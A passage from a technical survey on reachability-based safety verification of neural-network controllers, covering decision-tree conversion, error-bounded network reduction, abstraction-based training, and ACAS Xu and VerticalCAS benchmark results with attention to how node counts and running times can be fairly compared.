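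Many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs are impossible, and the algorithm never creates branches for them. Suppose the network had another neuron with the sum $x + 3$. This sum is positive wherever $x > -2$, so splitting that region would leave one side empty. Linear inequalities describe each region, so a linear program can detect an empty side before the algorithm splits the region.

The equivalence proof goes layer by layer. Within a leaf's region, each ReLU either passes on its sum everywhere or outputs zero everywhere. If the decision tree's formulas match the network's values at one layer, they must therefore match at the next, and so on up to the scores. The leaves cover the whole input space without overlapping, and the tree and the network break ties in the same way, so they always select the same command. Anything proved about the tree therefore holds for the network, which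 can remain in use. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and a linear-programming solver that rounds its results could wrongly discard a very thin region.

Removing the impossible branches keeps the size of the decision tree polynomial in the width of the network, if the numbers of inputs, layers and commands are fixed. For a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three commands, the bound in the proof gives at most about 1.1 million leaves. Keeping the impossible branches would give at least $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. For an ACAS Xu network, it is about $3 \times 10^{39}$ leaves. The actual number may be far smaller, but Chang and colleagues tested only networks with two or four inputs, and each took less than 60 seconds to convert.

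### What the conversion speeds up

Chang and colleagues compared networks with their equivalent decision trees on MountainCar and CartPole, using a solver for formulas that combine logic and arithmetic. The network's formula adds a variable and a choice between two cases for each ReLU, whereas every test in the decision tree's formula refers directly to the input.

They tried two ways of verifying the loop. One-shot verification writes all $T$ control steps as a single formula, which contains $T$ copies of the controller. Recursive reachability analysis covers one or two steps at a time, encloses all the resulting states in a box and starts again from that box.

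The largest reported speed-ups were for the recursive analysis. The decision trees made it up to 21 times as fast on MountainCar over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on CartPole over 25 steps. The speed-up grew with the number of layers in the network. This analysis keeps one box for all commands instead of building a tree of them, so the whole speed-up comes from less computation at each step.

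Converting a network to a decision tree simplifies the formula for each decision, but the number of possible command sequences still grows with the horizon, so one-shot verification can still time out. For a MountainCar network with a single hidden neuron, it exceeded the 60,000-second limit beyond 38 steps. The equivalent decision tree has only three leaves, but verifying it exceeded the same limit beyond 64 steps. The CartPole failures beyond 10 steps, mentioned earlier, also came from one-shot verification and affected both networks and decision trees.

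The same distinction would apply to a reachability tree. Running a box of states through the decision tree gives the exact list of commands the network can issue from that box, which removes the spurious branches caused by loose score bounds. An exact network verifier would give the same list, so the conversion saves nodes only compared with a looser analysis. The edges of the leaves also show where to cut the box so that each piece has only one command. However, several leaves may share a command, and cutting along every edge would then create unnecessary pieces.

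### A smaller network with a guaranteed error

A smaller network is quicker to analyse but gives slightly different outputs. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model*, bound this difference so that the analysis can allow for it. If $\Phi$ is the original network, $\hat\Phi$ the smaller one and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of inputs, the largest difference is

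$$\rho = \sup_{x \in \mathcal{U}} \lVert \Phi(x) - \hat\Phi(x) \rVert.$$

To compute it, they combine the two networks into one. Both networks receive the same input, extra layers that copy their values unchanged give the smaller network the same depth as the larger one, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. A network verifier then bounds the combined network's output. The bound holds only for inputs in $\mathcal{U}$, so the closed-loop analysis must also confirm that its state sets never lead to inputs outside $\mathcal{U}$.

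Xiang and Shao's test used an adaptive cruise controller with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, which outputs a continuous acceleration. They replaced it with a network that has two layers of five neurons and an error bound of 1.0234. Analysing three seconds of emergency braking, or 300 control steps, took 12.355 seconds with the original and 1.099 seconds with the replacement. The elevenfold speed-up comes entirely from analysing each step faster, because a continuous output has no separate commands to branch on. The speed-up probably excludes the time to compute $\rho$, which the paper describes as a one-time offline calculation.

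The printed guarantee contains an error: it widens the smaller network's output set by only $\rho/2$ in each direction, but the definition of $\rho$ requires the full $\rho$. For example, if the original network always outputs 1 and the replacement always outputs 0, then $\rho = 1$. Widening 0 by $\rho/2$ gives the range from −0.5 to 0.5, which misses the original's output. In the cruise-control test, the smaller network's computed set still enclosed the original's, but in general a sound analysis needs the full margin.

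With a finite command set, this margin can add branches. Suppose the lowest score wins and the smaller network's scores lie in the intervals $[l_i, h_i]$. Each original score may be lower or higher by up to $\rho$, so the analysis can remove a command only if its lowest possible score exceeds some rival's highest by more than $2\rho$. The list of possible commands becomes

$$\{\,u^{(i)} : l_i \le \min_k h_k + 2\rho\,\}.$$

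In the invented table of ACAS Xu scores used earlier, the smallest upper end was 0.8 and the node had three children. If those intervals came from a smaller network with $\rho = 0.06$, the threshold would rise to 0.92 and weak right would become a fourth child. With $\rho = 0.12$, the threshold would be 1.04 and all five commands would be children.

The error matters most where two scores stay close over a large region. In the earlier model of a decision boundary, where the score difference changes by 0.001 per foot, an error of 0.06 in each score widens the band where the tree may branch by 120 ft on either side. If the extra branches raised the branching factor from 1.2 to 1.4 over 20 steps, the tree would have 13 times as many nodes, which would outweigh an elevenfold saving on each node.

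Bounding the error in the difference between two scores could avoid some of these branches. If the smaller network makes both scores too high by the same amount, their difference is still correct. Xiang and Shao's combined network could compute this error with a different final layer. A smaller network may also have tighter score bounds, which would offset part of the margin, but the cruise-control test cannot show how much for a controller that picks from a list.

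### Decision trees that imitate a network

A decision tree can also be trained to imitate a network using examples of the network's decisions, a process called distillation. The resulting tree is usually much smaller than an exact conversion but may disagree with the network in some states. A safety proof for the tree therefore applies only if the tree replaces the network in operation.

At the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented a method for checking such controllers between control steps as well as at them. Each test in their decision trees compares one state variable with a constant, such as $x \le 3$. At the start of a control step, the algorithm passes the current state set down from the root:

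1. If every state in the set passes the test, the whole set takes the left branch.
2. If every state fails it, the whole set takes the right branch.
3. If the test separates the set, the algorithm cuts it at the threshold and sends each piece down its own branch.

Each piece that reaches a leaf then moves under that leaf's command for one control period. The algorithm thus preserves the link between states and commands, and in the one-dimensional example it would cut the root exactly at zero. If all the leaves that a set can reach have the same command, the algorithm does not split the set.

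Cutting still introduces some error. The plant's motion produces curved sets, which the tool describes with Taylor models. The tool encloses a curved set in a box before cutting it, so the pieces may include states outside the original set. According to Schilling and colleagues, this is the main source of over-approximation in their method, and the error accumulates when sets often cross decision boundaries.

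A decision tree with $\ell$ leaves can divide a set into at most $\ell$ pieces at each step, so $k$ steps can produce up to $\ell^k$ sets. The largest example from Schilling and colleagues, a quadrotor controller, has 89 leaves and runs for 30 steps, which gives a limit of about $3 \times 10^{58}$. The analysis still finished within minutes because usually only one branch was possible. They found that the running time depended more on the number of partial boundary crossings than on the size of the decision tree.

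The paper gives two sets of running times, one in a table of averages over ten runs and the other in the discussion of each system, and doesn't explain why they differ. The sizes below count both tests and leaves.

| System | Size of decision tree | Commands | Time in the table | Time in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 8 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 2 | 15 s | 40 s |
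| Two-link swinging arm, first controller | 7 | 2 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Two-link swinging arm, second controller | 9 | 2 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | 3 | 7 s | 16 s |

The quadrotor must follow a planned path inside a safety corridor. Its decision tree was trained on 500 decisions of a neural network that other researchers had already verified. Those researchers had to divide the starting set into 16 parts, each taking 10 to 59 minutes to analyse, whereas Schilling and colleagues analysed the undivided set. Part of the improvement may come from the different tool or from differences in how the two controllers fly the quadrotor. The paper reports no comparison of control performance between the decision trees and their source networks, so the effect of the replacement on performance is unknown.

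For the cart and pole, a containment check extended the proof to unlimited time. Containment held only for the pole's angle and angular velocity, the same two variables that Bacci and colleagues used in their CartPole template. The controller kept the pole within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of vertical. The method failed in a preliminary attempt at a harder version, in which the pole starts hanging downwards.

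Exploiting the controller's structure was essential. Schilling and colleagues gave the cart-and-pole problem to JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. It analysed the first four of 25 control periods in 22 seconds but stalled in the fifth, the first period in which it had to cut a set.

Replacing a network with a decision tree does not remove the theoretical difficulty either. Schilling and colleagues prove that verification over unlimited time is undecidable for decision-tree controllers, even if each command simply sets the plant's velocity. Over a bounded horizon the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, a class that contains every problem in NP. Both proofs make the control loop simulate a computer, as the earlier proof for neural networks does. The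 PSPACE result assumes that the input gives the number of steps in binary, so a short input can describe an exponentially long run.

### Training on abstract states

In these examples, the designer trains a network and then looks for an equivalent that is easier to verify. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) builds the simplification into the training. The method divides the state space into a regular grid and places a layer in front of the network. This layer replaces the exact state with the lower and upper bounds of its cell. With cells 0.1 wide, for instance, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the intervals 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3.

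A fixed layer rounds the network's input so that all states in a cell look identical to the rest of the network, which must therefore give the same action for all of them. Quantising the inputs of an already trained network has the same effect, but a network trained with the rounding in place can adapt to it. Ordinary training algorithms can adjust the rest of the network while this layer stays unchanged. A proof applies to the deployed network as long as the layer remains part of it.

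Their tool, BBReach, expands a set of boxes as follows:

1. It cuts each box along the cell edges that cross it.
2. It runs the network once on any state in each piece, which gives the action for the whole piece.
3. It encloses the motion of each piece under that action for one control step.
4. It joins resulting boxes that overlap or nearly touch.

Analyzing the network therefore takes only a single evaluation, whatever the network's size or type. But the cuts can create more pieces than the controller has distinct actions. A box that spans 0.15 to 0.25 in one variable and 0.15 to 0.3 in the other becomes four pieces, even if the network assigns the same action to all four cells. In one benchmark, with a starting area 0.1 wide in both variables and cells 0.02 wide, the first step requires about 25 pieces.

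Joining boxes brings their number back down. Two boxes can join if they overlap or lie close together in one variable and their edges nearly match in all the others. In an example with a tolerance of 0.02, one box covers 0.08 to 0.16 in the first variable and 0.30 to 0.40 in the second, and the other covers 0.17 to 0.25 and 0.32 to 0.42. The joined box contains both, and 22 per cent of its area belongs to neither. Boxes with different actions can join because the model has no one-step delay and the plant has already finished moving under the old actions. In the experiments, joining kept the number of boxes small, where it otherwise grew rapidly.

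Tian and colleagues trained four networks for each of seven control tasks with two to six state variables. BBReach proved that all 28 controllers reached their goal without entering an unsafe region. Polar, a forerunner of POLAR-Express, succeeded with 24. Verisig 2.0 could not handle the 14 ReLU networks and succeeded with 11 of the other 14. The next table gives example running times on a single processor core.

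| Task | Hidden layers | BBReach | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable benchmark | 2 of 20 neurons | 45.7 s | 17 s | 45 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 of 100 neurons (ReLU) | 128.1 s | 53 s | not applicable |
| Car following | 3 of 20 neurons | 15.4 s | 84 s | 113 s |
| Car following | 4 of 100 neurons | 15.2 s | 677 s | 2,617 s |

The last two rows show the effect on the time per node. Enlarging the network made no difference to BBReach but slowed the other tools by factors of about 8 and 23. Polar was faster than BBReach in seven cases, all on tasks where fine cells or more pieces slowed BBReach. The largest speed-up over Polar that the paper claims, 182 times, compares BBReach on 20 cores with Polar on one. With one core each, the largest speed-up was about 45 times.

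These comparisons involve different controllers, because the other tools analysed conventional networks that Tian and colleagues trained for the same tasks. To see whether the extra layer reduced performance, they trained each kind of network five times and plotted the rewards. The reward curves ended at similar levels, but the paper gives no final figures from which to calculate any loss of performance. Training with the extra layer took 7 to 81 per cent longer, an increase of at most eight seconds.

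Coarser cells made verification faster in the experiments. They also force the network to give the same action over larger regions, which should eventually harm control, but the paper does not report how rewards change with cell size.

All seven tasks use continuous actions, so it is again an inference that the method applies to a finite command set. It looks promising because the controller's decision boundaries would follow the cell edges, so boxes could match them exactly, which is impossible with the slanted boundaries of an ordinary network. Neighbouring pieces would often have the same command, so the analysis could merge them before enclosing the motion and avoid much of the extra work.

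### Training for fewer switches

A controller that switches commands less often could have a smaller reachability tree. Suppose it chooses between two commands and can switch at most once in 20 steps. From one root, only 21 command sequences are possible, compared with $2^{20}$, or about a million, without the limit. Allowing two switches gives 211 sequences, and allowing three gives 1,351.

Penalising switches during training would not guarantee these numbers, because the network might still switch more often in rare states, and the analysis would have to follow every switch it could not rule out. A fixed rule outside the network guarantees them if each node records how many switches remain. Julian and Kochenderfer's one-reversal rule for VerticalCAS works this way. The rule becomes part of the deployed controller, so it may prevent useful late corrections as well as harmful ones.

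Retraining can also make a proof succeed by changing how the plant behaves. The HorizontalCAS networks that were retrained to advise turns more readily gave the aircraft a larger safety margin, though presumably they also made it turn more often. The retraining did not reduce the number of cells or the computation needed to analyse the networks.

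## What the measurements show and how far they can be compared

Few studies of controllers with a finite command set report node counts, and it is hard to find one that gives the size of the same reachability tree with and without a reduction. Most report running times and the share of cases proved safe. Running time is a poor substitute for a node count, because it also depends on the hardware, the programming language and the tools that analyse the plant and the network.

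### The counts that exist

Several published numbers could be mistaken for before-and-after tree sizes. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* gives the number of leaves in each converted controller alongside the speed-ups, but those are not leaves of a reachability tree. Bacci and colleagues counted the polyhedra left after their program removed redundant ones, so their count does not show how many it removed. Tian and colleagues found that joining boxes kept their number small, but their controllers have continuous commands. The set counts in the star-set study of ACAS Xu come from a worked example about record-keeping, not from a measurement.

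*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* compares three merging strategies and includes a run without merging, which makes the comparison closer to a proper test.

A table in *BehaVerify* gives an example of fuller reporting, although it covers behaviour trees rather than reachability trees. A behaviour tree is a fixed arrangement of conditions and actions that a robot runs through to choose its next task. The paper compares two encodings of the same trees, a naive one and one called fast-forwarding. For each size, it gives the number of reachable states and the time to check one property in each of two formal languages, CTL and LTL. Every run had a five-minute limit. The state counts below are converted from the logarithms in the paper.

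| Nodes in the behaviour tree | Reachable states, naive | Reachable states, fast-forwarding | CTL time, naive and fast-forwarding | LTL time, naive and fast-forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 123 | 9 | 0.01 s, 0.01 s | 0.03 s, 0.01 s |
| 39 | 2,000 | 93 | 0.14 s, 0.01 s | 0.56 s, 0.13 s |
| 135 | 20,500 | 380 | 4.62 s, 0.06 s | 35.49 s, 1.31 s |
| 263 | 74,000 | 765 | 53.03 s, 0.11 s | over 5 min, 4.27 s |

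Fast-forwarding can reduce the number of reachable states and the checking time by very different factors. With 135 nodes, it reduced the states by a factor of 54 and made the CTL check about 77 times as fast, but the LTL check only 27 times as fast. With 263 nodes, it reduced the states by a factor of 96 and made the CTL check nearly 500 times as fast.

### What a fair test needs

To measure the effect of a reduction, researchers have to run the analysis with and without it, keeping the initial set, horizon, network, plant model and hardware the same. If the run without the reduction is too large to finish, the depth and node count its tree reached by the time limit are still useful.

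For the taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues modified their own tool to handle a fixed control frequency. They compared it with the earlier fixed-frequency method at 1 Hz, from the same initial states, instead of relying on published figures for that method. They could then use the modified tool as a baseline for continuous control.

Node count, time and coverage also have to be reported together, because coverage usually rises with the amount of computation and a single figure partly reflects where the researchers stopped. Akinwande and colleagues give an example from the braking system with a camera-based controller, for which an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak combined several control steps into one large network before bounding it. Combining more steps raised coverage but also enlarged the network, and three steps was the most they reported. Studies of joining could similarly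 report coverage at several node limits, instead of a single figure such as the 90.3 per cent for ACAS Xu.

Researchers also need to state which nodes they count. With five commands and a limit of five, an analysis may create 25 nodes at one control step, join them into five, and expand only those five. All three stages take computing time, but expansion usually takes the most. If a proof fails and the analysis starts again from smaller initial cells, the total should include the trees for those cells too.

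### How joining can save nodes and lose the proof

A node count can be misleading on its own. In an invented example, an aircraft has to pass an obstacle, and every position within 500 ft of the obstacle's centre line is unsafe. At one control step the tree has 20 nodes, ten with the command "weak left" and ten with "weak right". For each command, five boxes lie side by side between 700 and 1,200 ft to the left of the line, and five lie between 700 and 1,200 ft to the right.

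The analysis now joins the closest boxes with the same command until it reaches its node limit.

| Node limit | Nodes left | Positions in each node | Result at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 100 ft wide, on one side | safe |
| 4 | 4 | 700 to 1,200 ft from the line, on one side | safe |
| 2 | 2 | 1,200 ft left to 1,200 ft right | not proved |

A limit of four cuts the number of nodes by a factor of five without adding any positions, because the boxes on each side already touch. A limit of two cuts it by a factor of ten, but each remaining node stretches across the obstacle. A paper that reported only node counts would make the limit of two look better.

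The tenfold saving may not last. If the analysis splits the initial cell into eight after the failure, and each new tree also keeps two nodes at this step, the total is $2 + 8 \times 2 = 18$ nodes. That is almost as many as the original 20, and the new trees may still fail.

### A graded ACAS Xu benchmark

Such comparisons are easier when researchers start from the same problems. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed eight tests of increasing scope, T1 to T8. The intruder starts between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away and flies straight at a constant speed. Each test leaves some variables uncertain and fixes the others.

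Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of each test, first with both aircraft at the same altitude and then with more than 25 seconds until they lose vertical separation.

| Test | Uncertain variables | Collisions at the same altitude | Collisions with a vertical countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 0 |
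| T4 | position and heading | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | position and intruder's speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | both speeds and heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | position and both speeds | 4 | 0 |
| T8 | position, both speeds and heading | 8 | 0 |

The paper's column headings label its rates as percentages, but the caption labels them as collisions per million runs. Most of the rates are fractions, such as 0.2333, and a count of collisions in a million runs must be a whole number. The counts in the table are therefore calculated by treating the rates as percentages.

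Collisions are more frequent in most of the narrower tests because of the values Sheikhi and Bak fixed. In T1, for example, the ownship flies at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 1,019 ft/s, and Bak and Tran found most of their failures with this kind of mismatch. The broader tests include many harmless combinations of speeds, so random simulations rarely produce a collision.

Every test at the same altitude produced at least four collisions, so no sound tool can prove any of these tests safe as a whole. A comparison of tree reductions on them would therefore have to measure coverage. With the vertical countdown, six of the eight tests had no collisions in simulation, so a complete proof may be possible for some of them.

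Even T1 covers a large starting set. The intruder may start anywhere in a ring 2,400 ft wide around the ownship, an area about 230 times as large as the starting area in each of the ten ACAS Xu encounters that NNV and nnenum proved safe. The trees also have to be deep, because two aircraft flying head-on at the highest speeds need 25 seconds to meet when the intruder starts from the ring, and one of the collisions Bak and Tran found took 159 seconds.

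Sheikhi and Bak believe that current tools cannot handle T8, and a rough calculation supports them. With the cell size that Clavière and colleagues used (80 ft and 0.01 radians) and speed intervals of 100 ft/s, T8 needs about 12 billion initial cells, 61,000 times as many as in their experiment. That experiment took 12 days, so at the same rate T8 would take about 2,000 years. The uncertain speeds and longer encounters would also make each tree larger.

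The proposal includes harder variants too:

- The measured position of each aircraft may be wrong by 100 ft.
- A weak turn may be anywhere between 1.3 and 1.7 degrees per second, and a strong one between 2.8 and 3.2.
- The aircraft may respond to a command up to 0.25 seconds late.
- A simulated F-16 with 16 state variables may replace the simple aircraft model.
- The intruder may turn.

The first three widen the state sets, while the F-16 model adds dimensions. An intruder that can choose any of the five turn commands each second raises the maximum branching factor from 5 to 25. In the simulations, Sheikhi and Bak had the intruder hold one turn throughout, which alone made collisions 51 to 75 times as frequent in T8.

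The paper contains no verification times or tree sizes. It also sets no horizon or time limit, so researchers would have to agree on both before comparing their trees.

### VerticalCAS in the ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds an annual "friendly competition" for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of five tools on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers. All the tools ran on the same server with a 64-core processor.

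The benchmark with a finite command set is VerticalCAS, the system of nine climb and descent advisories that Julian and Kochenderfer analysed with a fixed grid. The previous advisory determines which of its nine networks it uses. The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it at one of four rates. The aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically for ten control steps. After those steps they are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so violating the requirement does not mean that they have collided.

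The full specification lets the pilot choose among up to three accelerations at each step. Because some tools cannot handle this choice efficiently, the organisers also allow them to always use the middle acceleration or always use the one that brings the aircraft closer together (the "worst" one). The next table gives the results. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration, and the fifth tool, immrax, has no VerticalCAS results.

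| Acceleration | Descent rate | Result | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 19.5 ft/s | safe | 0.197 s | 0.274 s | 0.020 s | 5.445 s |
| Middle | 22.5 ft/s | safe | 0.130 s | 0.275 s | 0.001 s | 3.619 s |
| Middle | 25.5 ft/s | unsafe | 0.033 s | 0.057 s | 0.0004 s | 3.592 s |
| Middle | 28.5 ft/s | unsafe | 0.034 s | 0.037 s | 0.0004 s | 3.603 s |
| Worst | 19.5 ft/s | safe | 0.096 s | 0.339 s | – | 3.618 s |
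| Worst | 22.5 ft/s | unsafe | 0.061 s | 0.053 s | – | 3.502 s |
| Worst | 25.5 ft/s | unsafe | 0.059 s | 0.031 s | – | 3.462 s |
| Worst | 28.5 ft/s | unsafe | 0.043 s | 0.027 s | – | 3.387 s |

The tools agree on every result, but their running times show almost nothing about tree reduction. CROWN-Reach, which extends alpha-beta-CROWN to closed loops, checks at each control step that only one advisory is possible. In the three cases it proved safe, the tree is therefore a single path of 11 nodes, with no branches to join or discard. The starting set is only 4 ft deep, which probably explains why the set never straddles a decision boundary. NNV took about 3.5 seconds in nearly every case, safe or unsafe, so most of its time may be fixed overhead.

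The full specification would be a more useful test, because the pilot's choices create branches. The "worst" results show that it fails at three of the four descent rates, since one dangerous sequence of accelerations is enough to violate it. The question is still open at 19.5 ft/s, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together at one step is not necessarily the most dangerous over ten steps. A different choice could lead to different advisories later.

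A calculation from the benchmark's equations shows how much a containment check could save. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards by the same amount, or do neither. If that advisory stayed in force for all ten steps, there would be $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of accelerations, but they would lead to only 681 different combinations of altitude and climb rate. For example, "up, down, down, up" ends in the same state as "down, up, up, down". With exact arithmetic, discarding duplicates would reduce the last level of the tree by a factor of 87 without losing precision. In the real benchmark the advisories change, so the saving would differ.

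The 2026 edition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), does not fill this gap. It describes the same 12 benchmarks, but with four tools because NNV did not take part. CORA again fixed the pilot's acceleration and reached the same eight verdicts, in 0.03 to 0.22 seconds.

### What the competition cannot separate

The tools differ in their set shapes, network bounds, plant analysis and programming languages, and each team tunes its settings for each benchmark. For VerticalCAS, the CORA and JuliaReach teams wrote special algorithms because their tools did not support several controllers in discrete time. A difference in running time therefore cannot be traced to any one of these choices. The organisers say they do not aim to rank the tools.

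On the cart with a rotating weight, one of the benchmarks with continuous commands, much of the difference in running time comes from the number of boxes the starting set is split into. With the ReLU controller, JuliaReach took 232 seconds and CROWN-Reach 2.8 seconds, an 83-fold difference. JuliaReach used 240 boxes and CROWN-Reach 12, which accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about four is harder to interpret, because JuliaReach analysed its boxes one after another, while CROWN-Reach can process several at once.

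Even "verified" can refer to different problems. CORA verified the competition's CartPole benchmark only after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume. The tool immrax models the controller as acting continuously instead of once per control step. It reported that a pendulum controller violates its specification, while the other four tools proved that the same network satisfies it under periodic control. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops.

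Running times can also change for reasons unrelated to the verification method. Sasaki and colleagues report that updates to the Julia compiler had considerably slowed JuliaReach's older code until its developers rewrote parts of it. A compiler update should not change the number of nodes, which is another reason to publish that number.

Comparisons within one tool are more informative. The obstacle-avoiding robot has two controllers of the same size, one trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states to make it more robust. In the 2025 competition, CORA took 423 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach took 129 seconds for the standard controller, splitting the starting set into 640 pieces, and 21 seconds for the robust one, with 25 pieces. Verifying the robust controller was therefore about six times faster with CROWN-Reach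 and more than 200 times faster with CORA. The two controllers may also steer the robot along different paths, so the gap may not come only from how easily each network can be bounded.
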